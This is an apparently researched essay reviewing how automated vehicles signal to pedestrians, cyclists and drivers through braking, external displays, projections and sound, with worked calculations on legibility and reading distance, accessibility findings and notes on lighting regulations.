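*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) examines how often people signal to each other in ordinary traffic. The study covered 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich, with one observer watching the pedestrian and another the driver. No driver honked, two flashed their headlights, and about 4% made a hand gesture. About 6% of the pedestrians gestured, while 89% looked towards the approaching vehicle.

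The researchers also questioned 144 pedestrians who had just crossed. People relied more on the vehicle's speed and distance than on anything the driver did, and about half of those in Leeds and Athens had used no information from the driver. *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, based on video of busy traffic, likewise describes explicit communication as "rare to non-existent".

However, the count in the three cities leaves out eye contact, the signal people most often mention when they worry about driverless cars. The observers had meant to record it but gave up after a pilot study because they could not be certain when it happened. In the questionnaire, 27% of pedestrians said a driver had looked back at them, so explicit signals may be less rare than the paper's title suggests. Most of the roads also had a speed limit of 50 km/h, and Lee and colleagues expect more signalling where traffic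 is slower.

Studies of where people look support that expectation. *External human–machine interfaces* (De Winter and Dodou, 2022) describes an experiment in which 36 people walked through a parking garage wearing eye trackers. They often glanced at drivers, but also at the wheels and backs of cars. In a study by Uttley and colleagues, pedestrians in a car park looked at the driver in 65% of encounters.

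The effect of a driver's eye contact depends on how far away the car is and how it is moving. In an online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues, which de Winter and Dodou also describe, people held down a key whenever they thought it was safe to cross. Eye contact made no difference while the car was far away, but it had a strong effect once the car was slowing down or waiting. People did not want to cross in front of a car that was driving off, even if the driver was looking at them.

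By a rough calculation, a pedestrian with normal vision can see a driver's eyes turn ten degrees to one side only from within about 7 metres. The turn moves each iris by about 2 millimetres, which at that distance spans one sixtieth of a degree, about the smallest detail people with normal vision can make out. A turn of the head is visible from further away, but darkness, sunglasses or glare can hide the eyes or the whole face. In the field experiment at Alcalá, the car began to brake 40 or 20 metres away, so even if someone had been driving, pedestrians would have had to judge most of its approach without seeing the driver's eyes move.

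Movement can also be hard to read, as in the two situations tested in *Investigating the Influence of External Car Displays on Pedestrians' Crossing Behavior* (Holländer, Colley and colleagues, 2019). In virtual reality, 32 people crossed in front of a car that came from behind them or had just turned a corner. A car slows down for a corner anyway, so a pedestrian cannot tell at first whether it will also yield. The car had either a blank display or one of three others: a grille that smiled, a walking figure or raised hand like those on a pedestrian light, or a robot in the windscreen that waved people across.

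People made the right decision in 98% of cases and mostly gave the car's movement as their reason. With a display, they still relied mostly on movement but decided faster, and they were fastest with the pedestrian-light symbols. This is good evidence that a display helps when movement is ambiguous. But the car was the only thing moving in the virtual street, so people could pay more attention to the display than they could in real traffic.

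### Braking that people can read early

Before adding a display, engineers can try to make the movement itself clearer. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, developed a way to do this for robots that work next to people. Motion is legible if someone watching can quickly and confidently infer the robot's goal. It is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect.

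Moving predictably can conflict with showing intent early. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the left of two cups that stand close together. The predictable path is a straight line, but for most of the way it could lead to either cup. Swinging out to the left is less efficient, but it lets people tell much sooner which cup the arm is reaching for.

The legibility of a movement is the probability that an observer assigns to the robot's true goal *G*, averaged over the duration *T* of the movement:

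legibility = ∫ *P*(*G* | movement up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) is larger at the start, for example *f*(*t*) = *T* − *t*, so a movement scores well if people guess the goal correctly early. To calculate *P*, the researchers assume that observers expect robots to act efficiently, so a goal becomes more probable if the movement so far would be an efficient way to reach it.

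*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a study of robots that meet people in a hallway, points out that a robot arm's goal is usually an object or a destination. The woman at the kerb needs to know only whether a car will yield, not where it is going, so the goal *G* can be yielding.

A car travelling at 30 km/h that has to stop 40 metres ahead could brake gently over the whole distance, keep its speed for 20 metres and then brake twice as hard, or brake hard at once for two seconds and then roll slowly to the stopping point. Suppose the woman starts with even odds that the car will yield, and that the odds double with every metre per second the car slows. This rule is invented for illustration, and the table covers only the first six seconds.

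| Time | Weight | Early, gentle braking | Late, hard braking | Hard braking, then a slow roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 s | 5 | 65% | 50% | 77% |
| 2 s | 4 | 77% | 50% | 92% |
| 3 s | 3 | 86% | 67% | 94% |
| 4 s | 2 | 92% | 87% | 95% |
| 5 s | 1 | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Legibility | | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Time until the car stops | | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13.0 s |

After two seconds, the woman is 77% sure that the gently braking car will yield, but has learned nothing from the other car, which is still travelling at full speed. In reality she would probably take the steady speed to mean it would drive on, so late braking would score even lower. The results from Alcalá also favour early, gentle braking, which made more pedestrians confident that the car would yield, even with the interfaces switched off.

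The gently braking car shows its intention more clearly, but it takes 2.4 seconds longer to stop than the late-braking one, and traffic behind it has to slow down too. The third option has the best legibility score, but the car takes 13 seconds to stop. The rule behind the table probably scores it too highly, because a car that is already crawling 25 metres away might be looking for a parking space. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites two studies suggesting that pedestrians may find a yielding vehicle harder to understand if it approaches slowly.

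Robots have a similar limit. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) used software to exaggerate a robot's movements and set a limit on how far these could depart from what people would expect. People understood the robot's intent significantly better when the exaggeration stayed within that limit. When it went further, they found the movement confusing and became less confident that they knew the robot's goal.

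Researchers have also tried to give cars movements with an agreed meaning. De Winter and Dodou describe an experiment by Sripada and colleagues, who showed 1,104 people animations of a car that shifted sideways in its lane to signal that it would stop. A shift towards the pedestrian made people think the car would stop for them, but the effect was small. Many thought the car was reacting to the pedestrian or that something had gone wrong. People have to learn what a movement like this means, as they would with a coloured lamp.

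### What people cannot learn from braking

Even well-planned braking would not have helped the woman by the van, who could not see the cyclist. Suppose the car would stop 6 metres further on for the cyclist than for her. If it brakes steadily from the same place in both cases, its speed after three seconds differs by only 1.2 km/h, which is too little for her to see. The car's position will eventually show her that it is not stopping for her, but only when it reaches the place where she might already be standing.

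A stationary car gives people even less information, because it looks the same whether it will wait for one second or thirty. They may also not realise that it is waiting for them to act. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (Wang, Hespanhol and colleagues, 2022) analysed 5.6 hours of video from a small electric vehicle that a person drove at walking pace through parts of a Sydney campus shared by vehicles and pedestrians. In one scene, a wheelchair user and two helpers were blocking a narrow entrance and had not noticed the vehicle. It waited for two and a half minutes, until a passer-by noticed the problem and asked them to move.

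A short sound would have solved this in seconds, but the driver avoided the horn so as not to disturb people. Most of the 304 encounters in the videos needed no signal. Pedestrians changed their path in 36% of them, and someone waved the vehicle through in only two. Even where people and vehicles share space, the vehicle's movement usually seems to be enough as long as people have noticed it.

### Stops that other people misread

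Human drivers stop and pause in ways that others understand. Brown writes in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) that people combine elements of movement to make or accept offers, or to show urgency. Driverless cars do this badly. Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen studied the problem in 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, most of it filmed by enthusiasts riding in the cars.

University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. A driverless car slows down and the two adults wave it on, but it stops next to them for 11 seconds. When they start to cross, the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

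The researchers call this "the halting problem". *Walking with Robots* (2026) summarises it as a car stopping when other people can't tell whether it is yielding. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes the same problem at American four-way stops, where a self-driving car waits too long and then sets off at the same moment as another car, so it has to stop again. Hannah Pelikan, who filmed self-driving shuttle buses for the same project, says that there is no "time-out mode" in human interaction. Even when a car stops because its software is unsure, other people will try to interpret the stop.

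The videos cannot show how often this happens, since people tend to upload rides where something interesting happens. The 2023 study also covers older software. But the scenes show how reasonable people come to misread a stop. The family had offered to let the car go first, and when it stayed still for 11 seconds, they took this as a refusal.

The car's main fault was that it neither went when the family offered to let it pass nor waited for them to cross. Pelikan proposes that the car should recognise when people are making room for it and go promptly. If the car had displayed "yielding" for those 11 seconds and then moved off, the family would have been in more danger, because they would have started to cross sooner and with more confidence. A warning that the car was about to move would have been useful if it came on before the wheels turned.

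A display is more useful when the car has a good reason to stop that nobody else can see. A car waiting for an ambulance that is still around the corner should stay stopped, and no change in its driving would explain why.

### Do cars need external interfaces?

Some researchers would leave displays off and concentrate on how the car drives. They argue that people lose very little when there is no driver, since they can cross without a signal from one. Lee and colleagues concluded from their observations that automated vehicles may need only limited explicit communication. Domeyer and colleagues, quoted by de Winter and Dodou, take the milder position that movement is the basis of communication on the road, but lights and other signals still deserve research.

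De Winter and Dodou set out three arguments against external interfaces and five in favour, without deciding between them. The two studies of where pedestrians look and the experiment by Onkhar and colleagues favour the supporters on the question of what is lost without a driver. Although people can manage without eye contact, it helps them in the last part of the car's approach, when it is slow enough not to be an obvious threat but might still not stop. Some people feel this loss strongly. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes a cyclist who waits to make eye contact at intersections and objects that "THERE ARE NO EYES" in a driverless car.

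The best experimental evidence for displays is that they can show people what a car will do before its movement does. In a virtual-reality study by De Clercq and colleagues, cited by De Winter and Dodou, people held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The car always began to brake 35 metres away, and its display changed at 50, 35 or 20 metres. People felt safe earlier with a display than without one, and the benefit was greatest when it changed at 50 metres, before the car began to brake. De Winter and Dodou call this "superhuman performance", because a human driver has no good way to signal that she is about to brake.

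Those who favour movement alone can reasonably reply that if the software can determine at 50 metres that the car will yield, the car could start braking then. The experiment kept the braking the same in every condition, so it could not show how much of the display's advantage would remain if the car braked earlier. But earlier braking delays the passengers and everyone behind them, whereas an earlier signal causes almost no delay. However, signalling earlier is also more of a commitment, because the software's decision could still change in the extra 15 metres.

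People generally say they like external interfaces. In the same study, 23 of 28 participants ranked the car without a display last. After meeting an automated shuttle in real traffic, 17 people told Forke and colleagues that its signals were necessary, eight said they were helpful but not necessary, and five said they were unnecessary. But liking the idea is weak evidence that a display works. When Cefkin and colleagues tested a light strip in a busy city, the people they interviewed hadn't noticed it, though most still said they liked the idea.

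That result is also among the opponents' strongest evidence, because a signal cannot help people who do not notice it. In another field study, by Shutko and colleagues, pedestrians looked at the car no more often when it had an external interface. Most of the favourable results come from virtual streets or car parks with little else to look at. De Winter and Dodou add that people may learn to rely on a display too much and follow it even when the car's movement contradicts it.

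Supporters of displays answer that movement misleads people too. Habibovic and Davidsson analysed 56 crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists at European intersections. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them. Watching the car is therefore not always enough, but the analysis doesn't establish that a display would have prevented the crashes. If an automated car fails to detect a cyclist, better detection would help her more than a better display. The car would have no awareness message to show, and the missing message would warn her only if she had learned to expect one.

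Disagreement among designers is a weaker argument against external interfaces. A survey found 70 concepts by the middle of 2019, and researchers still disagree about colours and whether to use text. This is a reason not to put many different designs on the road yet, but it is weak evidence about whether one good design would be useful.

On this evidence, a car should show its decision to yield through its braking wherever it can, because nearly everyone watches for braking and nobody has to learn what it means. De Winter and Dodou's third argument in favour of external interfaces is that they can show things other than what the car is about to do, including facts about the surroundings. Their example comes from International Organization for Standardization (ISO) guidelines, in which a car approaching a crosswalk shows the driver behind that pedestrians are crossing. That is a reason message,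 and the driver behind could not get the same information from any style of braking.

### The review of 620 publications

Tran and colleagues wanted to know whether a decade of research had brought the field closer to agreement. They searched four databases in July 2025 and found 2,400 records, or 1,961 without duplicates. After screening, 512 remained, and they added 108 from the reference lists of earlier reviews. They sorted all of these by topic and compared them with regulations and with companies' patents, concept cars and working vehicles.

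They could not combine the results into one average effect because studies used the same name for different measures and often did not report effect sizes. Instead, they used the 55 publications that were themselves reviews or classifications to find out what researchers agree on. This is a reasonable way to describe opinion in the field, but it is weaker evidence about what works. Reviews often draw on the same experiments, so several can repeat a recommendation without new support for it.

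The reviews agree that pedestrians and automated vehicles need some way to interact, and that any signals should be simple and describe the vehicle rather than tell the person what to do. They disagree about whether the vehicle's movement is enough or an external interface is also needed. They also disagree about whether signals should use light, text, symbols or sound, and whether showing what the vehicle will do matters more than showing that it has detected someone.

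Tran and colleagues think the argument over whether automated vehicles need external interfaces has lasted so long partly because people treat it as a yes-or-no question. They would instead ask when an interface is needed, for whom, and in what form. An interface may matter most where the situation is ambiguous or where automated cars are still new. Children, older people and people with disabilities may need more help than a pedestrian who meets these cars every day. A blind pedestrian can see neither the braking nor a light, so the argument that movement is enough hardly applies to her.

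They compare this with the debate over audible signals at pedestrian crossings. Many people once thought the ordinary lights were enough, and even the main organisations of blind people in the United States disagreed about whether the sounds were necessary. The debate eventually shifted to which crossings should have the signals and what they should sound like. The comparison is helpful, though an audible signal repeats what a traffic light already shows, while a reason message gives pedestrians information they can't get any other way.

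The new questions are better than the old one, but the existing research is poorly suited to answering them. Of the 620 publications, 88 examine movement and 89 examine the content of messages. Only 13 look at conditions that affect what people can see, such as darkness and blind spots, and only 10 look at places where automated vehicles are already operating or being tested.

Reasons get even less attention. Tran and colleagues say that messages can include intent, warnings, identification and the vehicle's state, but do not mention reasons. They also list the survey of explanations by Omeiza and colleagues among the "peripheral" reviews, which mention external interfaces only in passing. Hardly any researchers have compared simple signals of intent with reasons, so their agreement on those signals does not mean they found reasons worse.

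The review also reports that companies have put only the simpler designs on the road, although researchers and carmakers have proposed everything from smiling grilles to projected crosswalks. Zoox, an American company, uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators, for example. The few rules specific to automated vehicles are narrower still and deal mainly with lamps that show the automated mode. Tran and colleagues see this narrowing as healthy and propose that every automated vehicle should have the same basic set of signals, to which manufacturers could add others for particular places or groups of people.

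Most encounters don't call for a reason message, so it doesn't belong in the basic set. It fits well among the additions, for stops whose cause is hidden. Waymo's yellow pedestrian symbol for drivers behind the car was one such addition. To justify another, a designer would have to show that people by a parked van or behind a stopped taxi make fewer mistakes when told the reason than with clear braking and a simple yielding signal alone.

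## Designing the external display or sound

When a stop needs explaining, like the one beside the parked van, the designer has to fit the explanation on the car, and the woman at the kerb has to understand it before she acts on it.

### How much she can read

A car travelling at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) and braking steadily at 1.7 m/s² stops after

8.33² / (2 × 1.7) = 20.4 metres

8.33 / 1.7 = 4.9 seconds

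If it stops 3 metres short of her, it is about 23 metres away when it begins to brake.

The pedestrian will look at a display for only part of those 4.9 seconds. In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 people crossing a virtual street. They measured looking time from when the car was 20 metres away until each person stepped into the road. On average, people looked at the display for about 1.9 seconds when it showed a word or a symbol, and for 0.9 seconds when it was blank.

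The letters also have to be large enough. Suppose each one should cover 20 minutes of arc, or a third of a degree, a common recommendation for comfortable reading on a screen. At a distance *d*, its height must be

*h* = *d* × tan(⅓°) ≈ 0.0058*d*

which is 17.5 cm at 30 metres. Suppose also that a letter and the gap after it take up three quarters of the letter's height, and that the display is 1.2 metres wide, roughly the space between the headlamps. This is how much fits on one line:

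| Distance from the pedestrian | Letter height | Characters on one line | Time until the car stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 23 cm | 6 | 6.9 s |
| 30 m | 17.5 cm | 9 | 5.7 s |
| 20 m | 12 cm | 13 | 4.5 s |
| 10 m | 6 cm | 27 | 2.9 s |

Because "STOPPING" has only eight letters, a pedestrian can read it from 34 metres away, before the car starts braking. "STOPPING FOR CYCLIST" has 20 characters including spaces, so its letters must be smaller to fit the same display. She can't read it until the car is 14 metres away, when it has been braking for 1.3 seconds and she may have stepped out.

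The designer could leave out "stopping", because the braking already shows that. The remaining words, "FOR CYCLIST", are readable from 25 metres. A picture of a cyclist would take up less space. Even if it had to be twice as tall as a letter because its details are finer, two pictures large enough to recognise from 30 metres would fit side by side. So the display has room for a reason given in one or two words or a symbol.

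These figures depend heavily on the letter size of 20 minutes of arc. In good light, people with normal vision can make out letters a quarter of that size, but older eyes, rain and a dirty display call for larger ones. If 10 minutes were enough, the full message would be readable from 27 metres. Researchers have cited ISO 9241-303, a standard for electronic displays, as a baseline for text size, but Tran and colleagues note that its use for signs on vehicles, which people see from further away, is contested. Only six of the 620 publications in their review examine how distance and size affect legibility.

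### Lights, words, projections and sounds

Researchers have mostly studied lights (163 of the 620 publications) and displays (153). Sound comes up in 44, projection in 37, devices that pedestrians carry or wear in 27, and roadside equipment in 15. The channels differ a good deal in whether they can carry a reason:

| Channel | Could it carry a reason? | What people must learn first | What interferes with it |
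|---|---|---|---|
| Light band | Only in a code; better for awareness and intent | The colours and patterns | Bright sun, bad weather |
| Text | Yes, in a word or two | The language | Distance, viewing angle |
| Symbols | Yes, if the reason is easy to draw | Whom the symbol refers to | Distance, viewing angle |
| Road projection | Partly, by showing where the car will stop | Little for a line, more for a pattern | Daylight, uneven roads |
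| Speech | Yes | The language | Noise, other cars speaking |
| Bells and other tones | No; they can warn or attract attention | What the sound means | Noise |
| Roadside equipment | Yes, if it includes a display | Little, if it resembles existing signals | Its absence from most streets |
| Phones and smart glasses | Yes, to one person | How to use the device | Not owning or wearing one |

Light bands are cheap and visible from far away. Designers often make them cyan because the color has no established meaning in traffic, so people have to learn what it means. In Xu and colleagues' virtual street, a cyan strip pulsed while the car was slowing down and stayed lit once it had stopped. On a scale from −3 to +3, people's feeling of safety averaged 0.27 with no visual signal, 1.30 with the strip alone, and just over 2 with the strip and a word or symbol. Few pedestrians would learn additional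 patterns for cyclists or ambulances.

Text needs less explanation, but only for people who can read it. *Designing for Projection-based Communication between Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians* gives the usual objections: text excludes young children and people who don't know the language, and it is hard to read on a moving car. Symbols avoid some of these problems, but pedestrians can easily read them as instructions. Participants in Xu and colleagues' focus groups asked not to be given crossing advice, and the researchers adopted that as a rule. But they then chose a standing figure for "slowing" and a walking figure for "stopped", which anyone who knows pedestrian lights could take as "wait" and "walk".

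The viewing angle also changes as the car approaches. If the woman is standing 3 metres to the side of its path, she sees the display at 17 degrees from 10 metres away and at 45 degrees when the car stops 3 metres short of her. At 45 degrees the letters look about 30% narrower, but they are also much closer, so the wider angle matters mainly on screens that look dimmer from the side.

A projection on the road avoids that problem, and several people can see it at once. The design in the projection paper showed radiating waves when the car was moving and crossing lines when it was stopped, in traffic-light colours. Its designers tested it with 18 people in a virtual reality scene set at dusk, because projections are hard to see in bright daylight. Rough surfaces and overlapping projections from several cars could also spoil the image.

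One kind of projection could help the woman by the van, even though it wouldn't tell her that there was a cyclist. Xu and colleagues showed their focus groups a concept in which the car projects arrows up to 10 metres ahead and then draws a line where it will stop. If the line were beyond her, she could tell that the car would pass her before stopping. But with a 10-metre range, the line would appear too late. If the car is braking at 1.7 m/s² and will stop 3 metres past her, the line appears about 1.5 seconds before the car reaches her. A projector with a range of just over 20 metres could draw the line as soon as the car began to brake.

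Sound can reach the man who is looking at his phone. But tones convey little, and people disagree about what they mean. In an experiment by Dey and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues describe, some people found a bell calm and friendly while others heard it as a warning. Speech is clearer but slow. Xu and colleagues' car began to announce that it was decelerating 1.5 seconds after it started to brake, and the sentence took 1.3 seconds. In the 4.9-second stop above, that would leave people 2.1 seconds. The announcement could start sooner, and "stopping for a cyclist" need not take much longer to say. But everyone nearby would hear it, and announcements from many cars at once would be hard to follow.

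Roadside equipment and personal devices can show messages without taking up space on the car. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe "smart curbstones", whose lights tell people at the kerb whether it is safe to cross. A light at the woman's feet could also be meant for her alone, which is hard to do with a light on a car. But a city would have to install these stones wherever people cross. Glasses could show "stopping for cyclist" in her own language at any distance, but they wouldn't help someone beside her who wasn't wearing a pair. Neither can be the only channel for a car that drives all over a city.

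### Several people and several vehicles

Everyone who can see a car's signal may think it is for them. Two people standing a metre apart at the kerb are less than three degrees apart when seen from a car 20 metres away. A signal that pointed at one of them would have to be very precise, and both people would have to see which of them it was pointing at.

Xu and colleagues' focus groups disliked a display that pointed at the pedestrian. Six deaf or hard-of-hearing people and six researchers, designers and other specialists watched videos of six visual concepts. In one, a square at the bottom of the windscreen pointed towards the pedestrian and followed them across the road. It came last, with an average rank of 5.5 out of 6, and people rated it as much more demanding than a plain light strip (15.9 against 7.0 on a 21-point scale). However, only 12 people took part, they saw only one rather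 abstract pointer, and nobody tested whether it picked out the right person in a group. Kia and Volvo have proposed directed sound instead, but only for concept cars.

Naming the type of road user a message is for can work where pointing at them fails. The woman by the van can tell that "For cyclist" isn't meant for her, whatever angle she reads it from. The label can't distinguish between three pedestrians at the same kerb, but it doesn't need to if the car will wait until all three have crossed.

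Several vehicles cause a different problem, because a car can stop and signal truthfully while another comes past in the next lane. Tran, Parker and colleagues tested a possible remedy with 32 people in a virtual two-lane street. An automated car always stopped in the near lane. In the far lane, either an automated car stopped, a human driver stopped, or nobody did. Each person crossed under all these conditions with three designs:

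- The cars had no external interface.
- Each automated car had a light band and projected a green crosswalk when it stopped, whatever was happening in the other lane.
- The interfaces were connected. One stopped car projected a red crosswalk while the far lane was unsafe and turned it green once traffic there had stopped. A Wi-Fi symbol showed that the cars were connected.

| | No interface | Separate interfaces | Connected interfaces |
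|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 96 crossings | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Average time before starting to cross | 12.8 s | 10.5 s | 12.2 s |

People felt safer with either kind of interface than with none, but no safer with the connected one than with the separate ones. All the collisions were in the far lane. The differences in the number of collisions could easily be due to chance, and the virtual cars did not brake in an emergency. Participants blamed 13 of the 29 collisions on misjudging time or distance, partly because of the headset, and ten on assuming vehicles would stop or slow down for them. In three cases, people misread a separate interface, thinking the green crosswalk covered the whole street.

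The researchers conclude that connected interfaces encouraged cautious crossing. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, since people did not wait significantly longer with the connected interfaces than with the separate ones.

The red crosswalk was the main weakness. Some people refused to cross, while others saw a crosswalk and a stopped car and crossed as usual. Half of the 16 people who had received an explanation beforehand still found the colours confusing. Of the 16 who had not, 11 were unsure what the Wi-Fi symbol meant, and four were puzzled or annoyed that a car which had stopped for them was signalling them not to go. One asked, "Why should I wait?" The display warned them without giving the reason. The message "Car in next lane" would have explained why they should wait and where to look.

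### Signals that take the pedestrian into account

If a signal can distract people, a car might do better to show it only when they need it. In *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a display that lights up when the car's plan for who goes first seems to conflict with the pedestrian's.

The software starts by working out the acceleration that would bring the pedestrian to the point where their paths cross at the same moment as the car:

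*a* = 2(*d* − *vT*) / *T*²

Here *d* is her distance from that point, *v* is her walking speed and *T* is the time the car takes to get there. Suppose she is 3 metres away and walking at 1.2 m/s. If the car takes 2 seconds, *a* is 0.3 m/s². She would have to speed up to arrive at the same time as the car, so she will probably let it pass. If the car takes 4 seconds, *a* is about −0.2 m/s². She would arrive first without hurrying, so she will probably go.

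The researchers used 275 encounters from drone footage to find where people switch from waiting to going, and did the same from the car's side. The software then gives the pedestrian and the vehicle a value between 0 and 1, *s*ₚ and *s*ᵥ, for how strongly each seems inclined to go first. It combines them into a score:

cooperation = *s*ᵥ(1 − *s*ₚ) + *s*ₚ(1 − *s*ᵥ)

If the car's value is 0.95 and hers is 0.05, the score is about 0.91. They agree that the car will go, so the display stays dark. If both values are 0.1, each is waiting for the other and the score is 0.18. The display lights up when there is a conflict and the score is below 0.9.

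Thirty-two people tried the new display in virtual reality. When the car yielded, they started to cross 6.9 seconds after first looking at the car if it had no display, 5.4 seconds if its display came on at a fixed distance of 25 metres, and 4.8 seconds if it had the new display. They also reported paying more attention to other traffic with the new display than with the fixed-distance one (7.0 against 6.3 out of 10). The new display lit up in every trial in which the car yielded, so its advantage must have come from when it lit up rather than from staying dark. When the car did not yield, the new display lit up in only 17 of 32 trials.

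The message was a poor choice because the display read "WALK" when the car was yielding, even though a human-driven car was approaching in the other lane. A dark display also becomes ambiguous. On this car it means that the car and the pedestrian already agree, but on a car that signals only when it is sure, it means that the pedestrian should not rely on the car.

The method might work better for explaining why a car is stopping. A car stopping for a cyclist could show "for cyclist" only if someone else seemed about to act on the stop. Most stops would need no message, and the woman by the van would see one as she leaned forward. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the software would have to recognise her intention early enough for her to read the message.

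A pedestrian might also want to tell the car something. Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions Between Pedestrians and AVs*, built a system that lets someone wearing augmented-reality glasses speak or gesture to a car. The system recognises the request and sends it by radio, the car decides whether it can safely comply, and the glasses show whether it has accepted. This kind of reply could have helped the family in Copenhagen's video, who waved a car on and then had to jump back.

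In a survey of 124 people, mostly young Portuguese men, 68% ranked "Car, stop" as the best of five voice commands. "Car, go around that" had the lowest rating, and a few respondents objected to pedestrians having to direct traffic. For messages from the car, respondents preferred an arrow on the road showing where it was heading and a warning that a vehicle was approaching.

The working system took 0.37 seconds to process a spoken request on a device the pedestrian carried, and 0.44 seconds with help from a nearby server. A car at 30 km/h travels 3 to 4 metres in that time. In quiet conditions, the server got 2.9% of words wrong and the portable device 7.0%, though the test used computer-generated speech. The researchers rightly use speech for requests and leave emergency braking to the car. Their outdoor demonstration involved one person and one vehicle. On a real street, the car would also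 need to identify which of several people was talking to it, and someone whose request it refused would presumably want to know why.

### People who cannot see or hear the signal

Only 11 of the 620 publications focus on people's physical, sensory or cognitive abilities. Xu and colleagues say theirs is the first study of external interfaces with deaf and hard-of-hearing people. According to earlier research they cite, deaf pedestrians often look for a driver's eyes and use gestures to make sure the driver will stop, so they may lose more than others when there is no driver.

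Half of the 32 participants in a virtual street study were deaf or hard of hearing. Participants stepped into the road 7.1 seconds after the car began to slow when it gave no visual signal, and after 6.0 to 6.4 seconds with a visual signal. Speech did not make them faster, but it raised trust and the feeling of safety in the two groups combined. This is less surprising given that 13 of the 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants wore hearing aids or implants. On a seven-point scale, this group rated the need for visual signals at 6.4 and for sound at 4.3, and they disagreed much more about sound.

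The deaf and hard-of-hearing group also looked at the car for longer than the hearing group did (5.0 seconds against 3.3). The researchers connect this with hearing, but the deaf and hard-of-hearing group was also 20 years older on average, so age could explain some of the difference.

A blind pedestrian may not hear a quiet electric car braking. Xu and colleagues summarise work by Colley and others in which blind and low-vision people preferred speech to other sounds. A follow-up study in virtual reality suggested that spoken messages with more content could reduce mental effort. This is an argument for including reasons in the message, since a blind person who hears only "stopping" can't look around for the cause, such as a cyclist, as a sighted person can.

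Spoken messages also have to work on roads with several lanes. Colley and others also designed a system in which one car speaks for all the connected cars around it, with a message such as "I'm stopping, you can cross". People hesitated to trust it, partly because they thought of each car as separate. Their caution was reasonable because a blind pedestrian has few ways to check that all the cars are stopping.

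No single type of signal suits everyone. In an online study by Haimerl and colleagues, which included people with intellectual disabilities, sound alone did worse than visual signals or both together. A car that has to serve deaf and blind people needs both visual signals and sound, and they must convey the same message. Xu and colleagues' focus groups also asked for more than one kind of visual signal, so that colour-blind people could use a symbol and dyslexic people could use a light.

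### Cyclists and drivers

A band of light around the whole car can signal to people in every direction. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) put one on a virtual car and had 40 people encounter it on foot, on a stationary bicycle and at a steering wheel. The band pulsed slowly in cyan when the car was yielding, but nobody told participants what this meant.

On average, people felt safer with the band (1.62 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 0.64 without it) and said they understood the car better. The researchers conclude that one design can serve all three groups. What people did was less uniform:

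| Role | Situation | Effect of the light band |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Three cars at a crossroads, each of which had to give way to another | Entered the junction 1.3 s sooner |
| Cyclist | Riding straight on while the car waited to turn right across their path | Entered the junction 1.4 s later |
| Pedestrian | Crossing in front of the car | No significant difference |

The drivers' result makes sense, because the traffic rules left them in a deadlock and the light showed who would give way. The cyclists already had priority. They may have slowed down to look at the unexpected flashing light, or because they took it for a warning. The car yielded every time, so their extra caution did not benefit them here.

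The band also can't show whom the car is yielding to. At a junction, a driver and a cyclist might both see it pulse and both set off. Different symbols on different sides would be clearer, and could show the driver behind the car's reason for yielding while showing the people in front only its intention.

### What the rules allow

Vehicle lighting rules exclude some of the designs researchers test. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 108 limits the colours, positions, brightness and flashing patterns of exterior lamps, and Canada has an equivalent standard. A pulsing cyan band must therefore meet the limits on both colour and flashing. According to Tran and colleagues, UN Regulation 149, which covers road lighting from vehicles, allows only white symbols in projections. The green and red crosswalks in the virtual-reality studies would break that rule. A white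 line showing where the car will stop would meet the colour requirement.

In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 23735, which gives ergonomic guidance on visual signals from automated vehicles to the people around them. The guidance is not law, and it follows a 2018 technical report on the same subject. Xu and colleagues cite an ISO technical report to support showing what the vehicle is doing and leaving the decision to the pedestrian.

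Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives their starting date as January 2027 and lists testing, safety audits, monitoring and data recording among manufacturers' duties. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China submitted proposals on "human-machine interaction", but mentions no signal for people outside. These summaries don't establish whether the rules require or permit an external display, so a designer needs to check the regulation itself (ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139) and the lighting rules.

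China is also writing mandatory national standards based on the global regulation. Xinhua reports that they will strengthen training and information for users to prevent misuse. Like the companies' rider guides, this information is for the people who use the car.

### What companies have put on the road

Besides Waymo's roof display, Tran and colleagues found these signals, among others, on working vehicles:

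| Company | What people outside see or hear |
|---|---|
| Zoox | Coloured lights and ordinary indicators |
| Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai | Mainly the car's movement; no widely used external interface on public record |
| WeRide | An ordinary horn, used as local drivers would use it |
| Navya and Drive.ai | Text, symbols and emoji, sometimes with sound |
| Coco (delivery robots) | Lights, flags and operating sounds |
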